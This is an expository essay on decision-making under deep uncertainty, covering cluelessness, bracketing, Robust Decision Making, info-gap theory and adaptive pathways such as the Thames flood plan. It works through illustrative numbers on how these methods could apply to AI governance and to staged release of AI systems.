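If people represent complex cluelessness by a set of probability functions that rank different acts best, the maximality rule permits all of those acts. Greaves finds this unsatisfying because it treats their choice like that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally good bales of hay. A sensible person would just pick a bale, but people who feel clueless are troubled by their choice. A stricter rule permits an act only if no function ranks another above it, but when the functions rank different acts best, that rule may forbid every act. Greaves finds a third account most promising, on which there is no definite fact about whether each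 act is permissible.

Greaves is also unsure how much the problem matters. Decisions about going to war, raising taxes or having children have the same structure, and most people make them without despair. She suggests that people who feel paralysed about charity may be overreacting, or that their discomfort may have another cause.

### When saving a life and granting a wish cannot be ranked

Mogensen argues that the problem undermines judgments that nearly everyone thinks are easy. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which could save a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. All else equal, saving a life is far better than granting a wish, but the indirect effects may be much larger than either direct benefit. As an example, he cites a priest's report that Johann Kühberger, a former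 music director of Passau's cathedral, said that as a boy he had rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the evidence justifies only a wide set of probability functions, a donor who wants only to do the most good and follows the maximality rule need not prefer either charity.

Kollin and colleagues illustrate the case with invented numbers. Saving the child is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if people deplete its resources and 50 if they do not. The chance of depletion is 30 per cent if the donor grants the wish, and somewhere between 30 and 80 per cent if she saves the child. Granting the wish therefore has an expected value of 6, while the expected value of saving the child lies anywhere between −60 and 15. Neither option ranks above the other, even though saving the child has ten times the direct benefit. Saving the child becomes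 the worse choice if it raises the chance of depletion by more than 6 percentage points.

Some critics treat the conclusion as proof that one of Mogensen's assumptions is false. By his reasoning, they say, a kind donor might as well support an imaginary charity that spreads malaria. People are probably more certain that this is wrong than of any rule for imprecise probabilities. But being certain that the conclusion is false doesn't show which assumption to give up. A donor who decides to use one precise probability still has to choose it, and another donor with the same evidence may choose a different one.

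### Rules of thumb for ordinary decisions

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) distinguish substantive rationality, which is about what to do, from procedural rationality, which is about how to decide. They propose that for everyday decisions, a rule of thumb that simplifies or ignores long-run effects can be procedurally rational, even if they matter most to how things turn out. A person who tried to trace those effects would often be paralysed or spend far more effort than anyone could reasonably ask of her.

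The success of take-the-best and tallying gives this answer some support. Noisy information can make a prediction worse, and guesses about the next thousand years are extremely noisy. But researchers could test those rules against known outcomes, such as the sizes of German cities, whereas nobody can check whether ignoring long-run effects has produced better long-run results than considering them. The answer is also most convincing for ordinary choices, in which the long-run effects are a by-product. When a government decides whether to permit a transformative technology, those effects may be the very reason it is making the decision.

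Thorstad and Mogensen also doubt that imprecise probabilities are the right way to describe cluelessness, partly because the available rules for choosing with them permit too much. Kollin and colleagues reply that a description of someone's beliefs can be accurate even if it leads to an awkward rule for choosing. This seems right, but people who hold such beliefs still need a better rule.

### Bracketing

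Kollin and colleagues propose an approach called bracketing, which requires people to set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. To do this, they divide an act's consequences by beneficiary, which may be a person, a short episode in someone's life or a region of space and time.

In "bottom-up" bracketing, a decision-maker looks at each beneficiary separately, leaves out anyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. In the charity example, she doesn't know which donation is better for the future, so she leaves the future out, and saving the child wins by 10 to 1.

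This version can recommend an option that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose Plan A always gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 units to either Ben or Cleo, depending on an event with completely unknown odds. Plan B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of Ben and Cleo would get nothing under Plan A. Nobody can say which plan is better for Ben or for Cleo, so the decision-maker leaves them both out and picks Plan A because it is better for Ann. But Plan B produces 20 units in total whatever happens, while Plan A produces 11.

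Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a "top-down" version. The decision-maker looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which the comparison is clear, and chooses an option if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one. In this example, the comparison is clear for all three people together, so she chooses Plan B. In the charity example, the largest such group is the two children, so she still saves the child.

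*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) calls the bottom-up version a person-centred response to cluelessness. It is appealing because, if nobody can say which option is better for Ben, his interests seem to give no reason to choose either. However, a decision-maker who considers separate moments of Ben's life may find clear reasons on both sides and be unable to weigh them. Moral concern for individuals may justify asking what each person would prefer, but it's hard to see why it should require a plan that produces less good in every case.

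Both versions can also lead to cycles. Consider three options whose payoffs to two people depend on whether an event with unknown odds happens.

| Option | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 to Ann, 2 to Ben | 2 to Ann, 10 to Ben |
| B | 1 to Ann, 20 to Ben | 1 to Ann, 2 to Ben |
| C | 0 to Ann, 10 to Ben | 0 to Ann, 20 to Ben |

The decision-maker prefers A to B because only the effect on Ann is clear. She prefers B to C for the same reason. But in both cases, Ben gains more from C over A than Ann loses, so the decision-maker prefers C to A.

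Someone with these preferences might give up value for nothing through a series of trades. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first removing any plan that ordinary comparisons rule out, then applying bracketing to the rest. This stops the losses, but they accept that it sometimes requires choosing one option over another when bracketing, applied to those two alone, would favor the other. They also suspect that their method sometimes fails to recommend gathering information when people clearly should.

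### Does bracketing favour the near future?

Kollin and colleagues think that bracketing usually favours helping people in the near future, because the effects on them are easier to judge. This would reverse the conclusion of Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste, in which far-future effects outweigh near-term ones. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the theory, expects that if far-future effects were set aside, it would be hard to show that work on AI risk does more good per dollar than the best work on animal welfare.

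Whether donors should set those effects aside depends on whether they are clueless about them. Greaves and MacAskill have argued that every reasonable probability function implies that efforts to reduce AI risk save more than 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. They accept that extinction would clearly be bad, but they doubt that anyone knows which actions make it less likely. Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, for instance, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a weapon. There may also be important possibilities nobody has thought of, and no principled way to decide how much probability to reserve for them.

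Anthony DiGiovanni, one of their co-authors, goes further and argues that estimates of an action's impact should be so indeterminate that we cannot tell from them what is best overall. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) invited replies because nobody had produced a definitive one.

But the direction of an effect can be clear even when some possibilities are unknown. Someone can be unsure whether an unlocked gun cabinet adds 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent to the risk of an accident, but still be confident that it doesn't reduce the risk. The same may be true of measures such as testing an AI system before release, unless there is a specific reason to think they would backfire. Near-term effects can also be unclear. The commenter on the forum post adds that people may know so little about how an action affects some nearby group that they should set that group aside too.

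### Is it principled to set aside what may matter most?

Bracketing an effect, or leaving it out of the decision, is principled when its direction is unknown but merely convenient when only its size is unknown. Suppose permitting a technology now, instead of introducing it in stages, is worth 10 units to its present users, and a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 units to future people. Officials don't know how much permitting it now would change the chance of a catastrophe.

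| Change in the chance of catastrophe | Effect on future people | Result of bracketing |
|---|---|---|
| Between 5 points lower and 5 points higher | From +50 to −50 | Permit |
| Between 0.1 points higher and 5 points higher | From −1 to −50 | No verdict |
| Between 0.1 points lower and 5 points higher | From +1 to −50 | Permit |

In the top row, officials have reasons on both sides, perhaps because delay could let a careless rival build the technology first, so setting the future aside seems fair. In the middle row, permitting is clearly worse for future people, even though the size of the harm is uncertain, so officials can't leave them out. Because the two groups' interests conflict and the total effect is unclear, officials can't reach an answer with either version of bracketing. A ministry that permitted the technology in this case because "the long-run effects are unknown" would be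 misusing bracketing.

The bottom row is more troubling. Its range differs from the one above by only a fifth of a percentage point at one end, and nearly all of it suggests that permitting the technology would harm future people. Yet because a small benefit is also possible, bracketing gives those people no weight, and the ministry permits it. Cluster thinking would limit the influence of such a doubtful concern without reducing it to zero. That seems more sensible, although somebody would have to choose the limit.

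The result can also depend on how people divide the beneficiaries. Suppose a treatment is sure to improve a patient's life by 10 points this year and could change the rest of her life by anything from −30 to 30 points. A doctor who considers her life as a whole can't say whether the treatment is good for her, so bracketing gives no verdict. A doctor who considers each year separately can set aside the later years and recommend the treatment. Kollin and colleagues lean towards small units, such as episodes or regions, but their reasons are mostly practical. There is no principled defence for picking the unit after seeing which option it favours, or for ignoring a technology's long-run harms while counting its long-run benefits.

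Ignorance can also be a choice. A developer that never tests its system for a dangerous ability can truthfully say that it doesn't know what the system will do, and it may have a financial interest in not finding out. If a week of testing could show whether an effect would be good or bad, the developer should run the test before leaving that effect out of its decision.

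## How are policies tested against many possible futures?

Bracketing excludes the effects that nobody can judge from the decision. Policy analysts usually keep those effects in and ask which versions of them each policy would still work under. They look for a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across many possible futures, whether or not it is the best in any of them. Most of their experience comes from water supply, flooding and climate policy, where they simulate policies in hundreds of futures and write plans that state in advance what would make officials change the policy.

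### Running the analysis backwards

Robust Decision Making, which Lempert and other RAND researchers developed around 2000, reverses the usual order of work. In "predict-then-act" analysis, experts agree on a forecast and then recommend the best policy for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that under deep uncertainty this leads to gridlock when people argue about the forecast, and to overconfidence when they choose a policy that works only if the forecast is right. Their method starts with a policy that somebody has proposed and looks for the futures in which it would fail. It has four steps:

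- Frame the decision. Officials, experts and the people affected agree on the goals, the policies to test and the uncertainties that matter.
- Run the cases. Analysts simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each of which is one complete set of assumptions.
- Find the weaknesses. They search the results for the conditions that separate a policy's failures from its successes.
- Compare the trade-offs. Officials consider what it would cost to remove each weakness, then revise the policies and run the cases again.

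The third step is called scenario discovery. A good description of a policy's failures covers most of them, includes few successes and uses few conditions. Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 200 futures, and 45 of the 200 are both dry and expensive. If the policy fails in 40 of those 45, "dry and expensive" covers 80 per cent of the failures, and 89 per cent of the futures it describes are failures. Adding a third condition might exclude the five successes but would probably exclude some failures too.

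In exploratory modelling, analysts use a simulation only to trace what would follow from each set of assumptions, so it doesn't have to predict what will happen. This lowers the standard that the model has to meet, but the model must still get the consequences of each set of assumptions right, and that can be as hard to check as a forecast.

### A water plan for southern California

In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California, adopted a long-range plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75 per cent and of recycled water by 600 per cent. The plan did not account for climate change. Two years later, RAND tested it in 200 futures that varied the climate, the agency's success in meeting its own targets, the price of imported water and the spread of water-saving technology. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost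 of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original best estimate.

The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, and they did harm only when they occurred together. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10 per cent, the share of it that soaked into the aquifers had to drop by at least 3 per cent, and climate change had to affect imported water more than the agency expected.

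RAND then tested an adaptive version of the plan. The agency would take the same early actions, but every five years it would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a set limit. This version failed in only about 30 futures. Adopting every listed improvement at once would have removed nearly all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose the adaptive plan with some extra recycling and storage, which failed in 25 futures.

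Most of the gain therefore came from agreeing to revisit the plan every five years. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis also won over ratepayers who doubted climate change, which is plausible, since people could see where the plan was weak without accepting a forecast. But these are RAND's accounts of its own method, and the counts measure performance in a model, not whether the region's water supply has been better than it would have been under the old plan.

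### From many factors to a few

RAND's study of terrorism insurance shows that a wide search of possible futures can find what a best estimate leaves out. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress guaranteed to cover insurers' losses from very large attacks. When the guarantee was up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Neither had a way to represent uncertainty about what a future Congress would do, so both assumed that without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

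RAND ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors, including how much Congress would pay the uninsured, which ranged from nothing to full compensation. Whether the guarantee saved money depended mostly on that payment and on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. The guarantee was cheaper for taxpayers at almost any level of compensation above zero, and Congress renewed it.

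In both studies, the analysts examined every factor they could think of and found that two or three mattered. In other cases, a single condition could decide the result. Finding a dominant factor this way is better than picking one at the start, because the analysis shows that the other factors could vary widely without changing the result. That finding holds only within the ranges the analysts tested.

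### Plans that say when to switch

The California agency's plan had a single rule for dealing with one gap. Adaptive pathways extend the idea to a sequence of decisions. Planners map out several courses of action, identify the signs that would justify switching between them, and set a deadline for each choice.

A leading example is the plan to protect London and the Thames Estuary from tidal flooding. Global climate models can't reliably predict local conditions a century ahead, so planners risk building a river wall too low to protect historic parts of the city, or so high that it wastes billions of pounds. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the first version of the plan with its partners in 2012. The agency's review of the first ten years, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), describes a set of pathways and a framework for switching between them as climate projections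 change.

The largest choice concerns the Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates that close against dangerous tides. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists four options for the end of the century: improve the barrier, add flood storage to it, build a new one, or build one with locks so that boats could still pass when it closed for ordinary high tides. Meanwhile, the Environment Agency (2021) monitors indicators such as sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, the barrier's operation and public attitudes to flood risk. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency reviews the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten.

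The first full review confirmed that sea-level rise had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier forward from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. The original plan had favoured two of the barrier options, but new estimates put the costs and benefits of all the options much closer together, so the agency kept them all open. It also found that it had projected about twice as much tidal habitat loss as it should have.

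The agency must decide about the barrier so early because whatever it chooses must be working by 2070. Suppose, as an invented example, that the defences are adequate until the sea has risen 90 centimetres, the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. The planners must decide by the time the sea has risen 60 centimetres. If it rises by 2 centimetres a year instead, they must decide by 30 centimetres. The right trigger therefore depends on both the size of the danger and how fast it is growing, and a trigger suited to slow change would come far too late if change sped up.

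London's experience is good evidence that an institution can revise a long-term plan before a disaster forces it to. Reviewing the plan every five years works because sea level changes by only centimetres between reviews, so the example is weaker evidence about technologies that change faster than institutions can respond.

### When the robust policy is the drastic one

A robust policy, which has to do acceptably in many futures, is sometimes a compromise between them. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an earlier RAND study, by David Robalino and Lempert, that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology and a mixture of the two across 1,611 plausible futures. The mixture could do better than the tax alone if consumers differed in their preferences and either learned from one another's purchases or benefited from technology that got cheaper as more people used it.

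*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026) reached a much less moderate result. The researchers assembled 100 versions of the models that economists use to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The versions differed in their assumptions about population and growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage. The researchers found the best policy for each version, tested each policy in all 100 versions, and selected the one with the smallest maximum regret.

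That policy eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, earlier than about 80 per cent of the candidates. It keeps peak warming between 1.8°C and 2.6°C in every version, compared with a range of 1.8°C to 5°C across all combinations of policy and version. A policy that maximises average welfare, with every version treated as equally likely, reaches net zero nearly thirty years later.

This is because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon produces, on average, four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and in the worst cases fifteen times as much. Most of the highest regrets come from versions in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the losses accumulate.

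The comparison with the equal-weights policy is harder to interpret. Rennels and colleagues also selected the policy with the lowest average regret, which also reaches zero in 2050. But minimising average regret over equally weighted futures should select the same policy as maximising average payoff. In the government's table, for example, each option's average payoff and average regret add up to 48.3, so the option with the highest average payoff must have the lowest average regret. The thirty-year gap must therefore come from something else, perhaps the units in which the study measures regret, or the researchers' decision to optimise the equal-weights policy separately instead of picking it from the 100 candidates. The gap is therefore not good evidence of what aversion to regret does by itself.

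The study's authors also acknowledge that its policies never change as people learn more, and that few models of the cost of cutting emissions were available to include. With more futures in which cutting emissions is ruinously expensive, rapid cuts would cause more regret. Still, the study clearly illustrates that a robust policy can be at one end of the range, because when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, a policy may have to guard strongly against the worse one to perform acceptably in every future.

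### Starting from the point of failure

Decision theorists have paid little attention to these methods, perhaps because many of them lack a rule for making the final choice. Helgeson explains that the methods instead offer a way to set up the table of options and states. The usual approach to adapting to climate change is to forecast a region's climate in as much detail as possible and then look for options. The forecast is expensive, and it may be most accurate about variables that turn out not to matter to the decision.

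A "bottom-up" analysis starts with a policy and a standard the policy has to meet. In a simplified example based on Boston's water supply, the policy is to leave the reservoirs as they are, and the standard is a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in any given year. The analysts work backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the system would fall short. Climate scientists then have to judge the likelihood of only two states, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough".

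Broad states usually lose detail, and "Too Dry" covers both a system that is 94 per cent reliable and one that is 50 per cent reliable. The boundary between the states also applies to only one policy. A larger reservoir would fail at a different point, so analysts would have to draw a new boundary to test it fairly.

### Doing well enough in most futures

RAND's researchers leave the final choice to officials but recommend a standard for it, robust satisficing, which means preferring the policy that does well enough across the widest range of futures. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine whether this rule is defensible. The rule can apply to futures directly or to sets of odds. Suppose three advisers give the government different chances of catastrophe but agree on a 30 per cent chance that the technology is harmful but correctable. The table shows the expected values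 of two of the government's options.

| Chance of catastrophe | Permit now | Approve in stages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 66 | 56.5 |
| 10 per cent | 56 | 52 |
| 30 per cent | 16 | 34 |

An older rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, picks the option that is best under the largest number of possible sets of odds. If these three sets are the only ones, permitting wins by two to one. Under robust satisficing, the government first sets a minimum acceptable result. If it requires at least 30, staging passes under all three sets of odds and permitting under two, so staging wins. If it requires at least 55, permitting passes under two and staging under only one, so permitting wins. The rule also ignores how badly an option fails, so changing the 16 in the table to −1,000 would not change the count.

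Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two rules to ways of voting. Starr's criterion counts the sets of odds under which each option is best, much as an ordinary election counts voters' favourites. Robust satisficing counts the sets of odds under which each option is acceptable, much as approval voting counts every option a voter approves of. In an ordinary election, similar options can split the vote. If 60 per cent of voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies to a tax alone, the mixture wins, but if the ballot offers two versions of the mixture, each may get 30 per cent and lose to the tax with 40. Approval voting avoids the problem because most voters who approve of one mixture would approve of the other. Vote splitting matters in policy because analysts can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

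The advantage depends on a fixed standard, but RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" as having small regret. A policy's regret depends on which other options are on the list, as the government found when somebody proposed an emergency programme. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute standard, especially for catastrophes. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

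Another objection is that a rule that accepts any "good enough" policy might accept one that is worse than an available alternative in every future. A simple answer is to screen policies for robustness first, then use other criteria to choose among those that pass. Mogensen and Thorstad think a more serious problem is that, even if approval voting is better than ordinary voting, other ways of combining votes need no standard of acceptability. They leave open whether any of these would be better than approval voting.

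### Do the futures bring probabilities back?

Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds looks a lot like assigning probabilities. If one policy succeeds in 170 of 200 futures and another in 140, and we prefer the first because it succeeds in more futures, we seem to be assuming that the futures are about equally likely. Leaving a future out of the simulation has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

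The problem also arises for sets of odds. If the government treats its three advisers as equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is the average of 5, 10 and 30 per cent, or 15 per cent. It then has the single probability that it said it could not defend, and can choose staging because its expected value is higher, at 47.5 against 46. Savage raised this objection to probabilities of probabilities in general.

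Mogensen and Thorstad offer a defense of robust satisficing. The argument from averages assumes that one of the advisers is right and that the government doesn't know which. But the evidence may be too thin to support any exact figure. In that case, the three figures together describe what the government knows, and none of them could be the correct one, so counting them doesn't give a probability. They doubt that everyone will be persuaded, and they note that RAND's researchers often call probabilities "unknown", as if a correct figure existed. The reply also fails for futures themselves, since exactly one of them will happen.

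A more practical reply is that analysts can often avoid counting. The terrorism study ended with a map of the conditions under which the guarantee would save money, and members of Congress could judge which conditions were realistic. They still had to judge likelihood, but for two factors instead of 17, and a very rough judgment was enough.

Counting failures also doesn't require weighting futures by their likelihood when one policy fails only in futures where the other fails too. If this was true of the adaptive water plan compared with the original, the adaptive plan was safer however likely each future was. But if two plans fail in different futures, somebody has to decide which failures to worry about, and calling the futures "plausible" isn't enough to decide that.

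### The dispute over info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, has a similar aim but starts from a best estimate. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable result and asks how far the truth could be from the estimate before a policy would fail to meet that minimum. The policy that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

Suppose the government's best estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and the government requires a policy to have an expected value of at least 30. Permitting meets that requirement until the chance reaches 23 per cent, and staging until it reaches about 34 per cent. The estimate can therefore be too low by about 24 percentage points under staging, compared with 13 under permitting, before the policy fails the requirement.

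Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician who works on operations research, has argued for years that info-gap analysis is unsuited to severe uncertainty. If the starting estimate is little better than a guess, there is no reason to care most about the futures closest to it. For example, one policy might be acceptable whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 30 per cent and fail above that, while another fails only between 15 and 20 per cent. Starting from an estimate of 10 per cent, an info-gap analyst prefers the first policy, because it can tolerate an error of 20 points and the second only 5. An analyst who tests the whole range will usually prefer the second, because it fails in a much smaller part of that range.

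Sniedovich also argues that the theory is maximin under another name, since for any given size of error it judges a policy by its worst result. Ben-Haim replies that maximin requires people to know the worst case, whereas an info-gap analyst sets no limit in advance on how wrong the estimate might be. The two methods do require different inputs, but that doesn't answer the complaint about starting from a guess. The theory seems most useful when the estimate deserves some trust and people want to know how much error they can tolerate.

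The choice of method may matter less in practice. In 2012, Jim Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied info-gap theory and Robust Decision Making to the same climate policy problem and got similar but not identical recommendations.

### Rules of thumb for institutions

In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad argues that these methods are closer to rules of thumb such as take-the-best, except that they suit institutions instead of individuals. It may therefore be a mistake to judge them as complete theories of rational choice. Most of the rules researchers have found in organisations are very specific. The technology company Cisco, for instance, would buy only firms with at most 75 employees, of whom at least 75 per cent were engineers. Testing a plan against many futures is a more general method, which water agencies, defence ministries and flood planners can all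 use.

Institutions also need different rules from individuals. They have time for long analyses, and their decisions often have high stakes. Thorstad notes that a shopper may sensibly pick a satisfactory apple in a few seconds, but it is much less obvious that anyone should buy an orchard that way. Institutions also decide collectively, and their members may not share a set of probabilities or a ranking of outcomes. Thorstad points out that such a group can struggle even to agree on what counts as satisfactory. This is a problem for robust satisficing, which depends on that agreement. The California case would have gone differently if the agency's managers had been unable to agree on 20 per cent.

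Rules of thumb need evidence that they work. Mogensen and Thorstad observed in 2020 that these methods were too new to have a track record, because they apply to policies whose results take decades to appear. Nobody yet has the results needed to compare long-term policies chosen by these methods with policies chosen in other ways. For now, the case for treating the methods as good rules of thumb rests mainly on how well they seem to fit institutions.

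### RAND's review of AI forecasts

RAND has also considered how governments should plan for artificial general intelligence when nobody knows when it will arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also disclose that three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, did the primary drafting, while researchers directed, checked and revised the text. This is slightly at odds with the recommendation, because three such organisations developed the models.

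The forecasts are unstable. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for the full automation of labour, which depends on adoption as well as ability, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues advise using forecasts to build scenarios for planning rather than optimising for any one date.

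Their sixth chapter examines the argument that governments should prepare for the technology to arrive early because too little preparation would do more harm than too much. If it came in the early 2030s, unprepared governments might face dangerous systems without safeguards. If it came in 2050, governments that had prepared would have spent money early on testing, staff and monitoring that would be useful anyway. But badly designed rules can protect large firms from new competitors, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research whose loss nobody will notice. The chapter also warns that the argument can justify almost any amount of spending.

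How strongly the asymmetry supports preparing depends on the decision rule. Suppose preparation costs 40 and would prevent a loss of 100 if the technology came early. A government that prepares has a regret of 40 if the technology comes late, while one that doesn't has a regret of 60 if it comes early, so minimax regret favours preparing. Expected value favours preparing only if the chance of an early arrival is above 40 per cent. People who cite the asymmetry without giving odds are therefore relying on something like the regret rule, and they ought to defend it.

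Sarma and colleagues get around the dispute by sorting policies according to how much they depend on the date. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, the tracking of trends and forums for international cooperation are useful whether the technology arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if it comes soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it comes late. The chapter also matches different kinds of policy to different signals:

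| Policy | When to act | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a system demonstrates a dangerous ability | Officials need access before release |
| Research and competitiveness | Continuously | Stopping and restarting is costly |
| Jobs and training | When effects on work and wages appear | Support programmes take years to build |

This sorting is sensible, but it isn't based on simulations. The chapter doesn't test the supposedly robust investments in a range of futures or look for conditions in which they would fail. For example, a government testing laboratory might do little good if developers refused it access or if its approval gave the public false confidence.

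The report also warns against indicators that would set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as professional examinations, without any dramatic change in policy. But the report does recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects that take people several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. This is consistent with its warning if a trigger only requires officials to reassess policy, as the reviews do in London. However, the Thames plan also has deadlines, and without one officials can easily postpone a reassessment. It would also be hard to judge whether AI had automated more than half of AI research, since it might write most of a laboratory's code while people still chose nearly every experiment.

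Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that much of this preparation would come too late if the shortest forecasts are right. They consider annual assessments too slow if transformative systems could arrive in the late 2020s. Planners face the same difficulty when the sea rises rapidly, but with transformative systems the time between the warning and the danger could be shorter than the time it takes to pass a law.

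### Has anyone tested an AI policy this way?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to take an AI policy through all four steps of Robust Decision Making. RAND says it uses the method for water, energy and coastal resilience. In a 2025 paper on the "Great Acceleration", the surge in human activity and its effects on the planet since about 1950, Lempert argues that experts should work with several models, keep learning and develop robust solutions with the public. That advice is general and could apply to AI, but the paper doesn't test an AI policy. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he demonstrates Robust Decision Making on carbon taxes and technology subsidies. Sarma and colleagues write only that exploratory modelling "could supplement" existing approaches to AI.

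Others have proposed applying these methods to AI. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a forum post, argues that methods for deep uncertainty suit AI because its effects depend on both the technology and how people and institutions respond. A related post, *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, explains the simulation techniques to policy researchers. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* suggests building a shared software model of the parts of the problem that interest many research groups, possibly with consultants to adapt it for each group. These are plans for research, and none reports which AI policies work in which futures.

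A small invented example shows what a study might contribute. Suppose a government is unsure whether a new AI system is dangerous, whether its tests would miss the danger, and whether a careless rival would release a similar system if the government waited. These three yes-or-no questions give eight possible futures. A policy fails if a dangerous system gets out unchecked.

| Policy | Fails when | Futures in which it fails |
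|---|---|---|
| Permit now | The system is dangerous | 4 of 8 |
| Approve in stages | It is dangerous and the tests miss it | 2 of 8 |
| Wait | It is dangerous and a rival releases it | 2 of 8 |
| Wait, but switch to stages if a rival gets close | It is dangerous, a rival gets close and the tests miss it | 1 of 8 |

Counting the futures in which each policy fails can't settle the choice between staging and waiting, because they fail in different ones. Officials would have to judge whether their tests are more likely to be unreliable than their rivals are to be careless. The adaptive policy fails only in futures where both staging and waiting would fail, so it is safer than either, however likely each future is. But it gives up the technology's benefits for as long as no rival appears, and officials would have to weigh that trade-off in the fourth step. It also depends on officials learning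 about the rival in time, which the eight futures don't take into account.

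## Should a policy wait for evidence or act at a set threshold?

An adaptive plan commits officials to respond to evidence that arrives later, but they still have to decide what to do until it arrives. If a step can't be undone, it may be better to learn more before taking it. Waiting has drawbacks too, especially when a rival may move first. Some AI companies have tried to settle the question in advance by promising to add safeguards, or to stop, once a model reaches a set level of ability. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had to decide what such promises required of them.

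### What is waiting worth?

Suppose a government is deciding whether to license a technology that it could never withdraw. Licensing it gains 10 if the technology is safe, which has a probability of 0.8, and loses 30 if it isn't. Licensing now therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. Waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is safe, but would cut the gain to 8. The government would then license it only if it is safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 8, or 6.4.

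The value of information is the benefit of learning before deciding. If the government could freely learn the truth today, its expected gain would be 0.8 × 10, or 8, which is 6 more than it would expect from acting without it. Delay reduces that advantage by 1.6 on average, so waiting is better by 4.4. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open so that later information can affect it. In the 1970s, the economists Kenneth Arrow, Anthony Fisher and Claude Henry showed that even someone with no dislike of risk should count the loss of an option against an irreversible step.

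If the government could withdraw the technology after losing only 3, acting now would be worth 7.4 and waiting would be a mistake. The choice also depends on how reliable the research is. If a year of research never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a real danger, waiting is still better as long as the research catches at least 27 per cent of dangerous technologies. A government that would license the technology whatever the research found has no reason to wait for the results.

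Rivals can make acting now the better choice. If they would take most of the market during the delay and cut the gain to 2, waiting is worth only 1.6, compared with 2 for acting now. Waiting is worth even less if a rival would release the same technology and everyone would suffer the loss. The government would then forfeit most of the gain without avoiding the danger, so waiting is worth 1.6 − 6, or −4.4. If the rival waits too, waiting is still worth 6.4. Assuming that acting now is worth 2 whatever the rival does, the government should wait only if it is at least 59 per cent confident that the rival will.

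### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, investments and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city could easily have limited cars in 1900, for example, but hardly anyone then could have predicted the traffic of 1960. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct cheaply if wrong, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

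The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls a version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Radical Optionality* points out that earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to wide use, whereas AI's abilities can advance noticeably within months.

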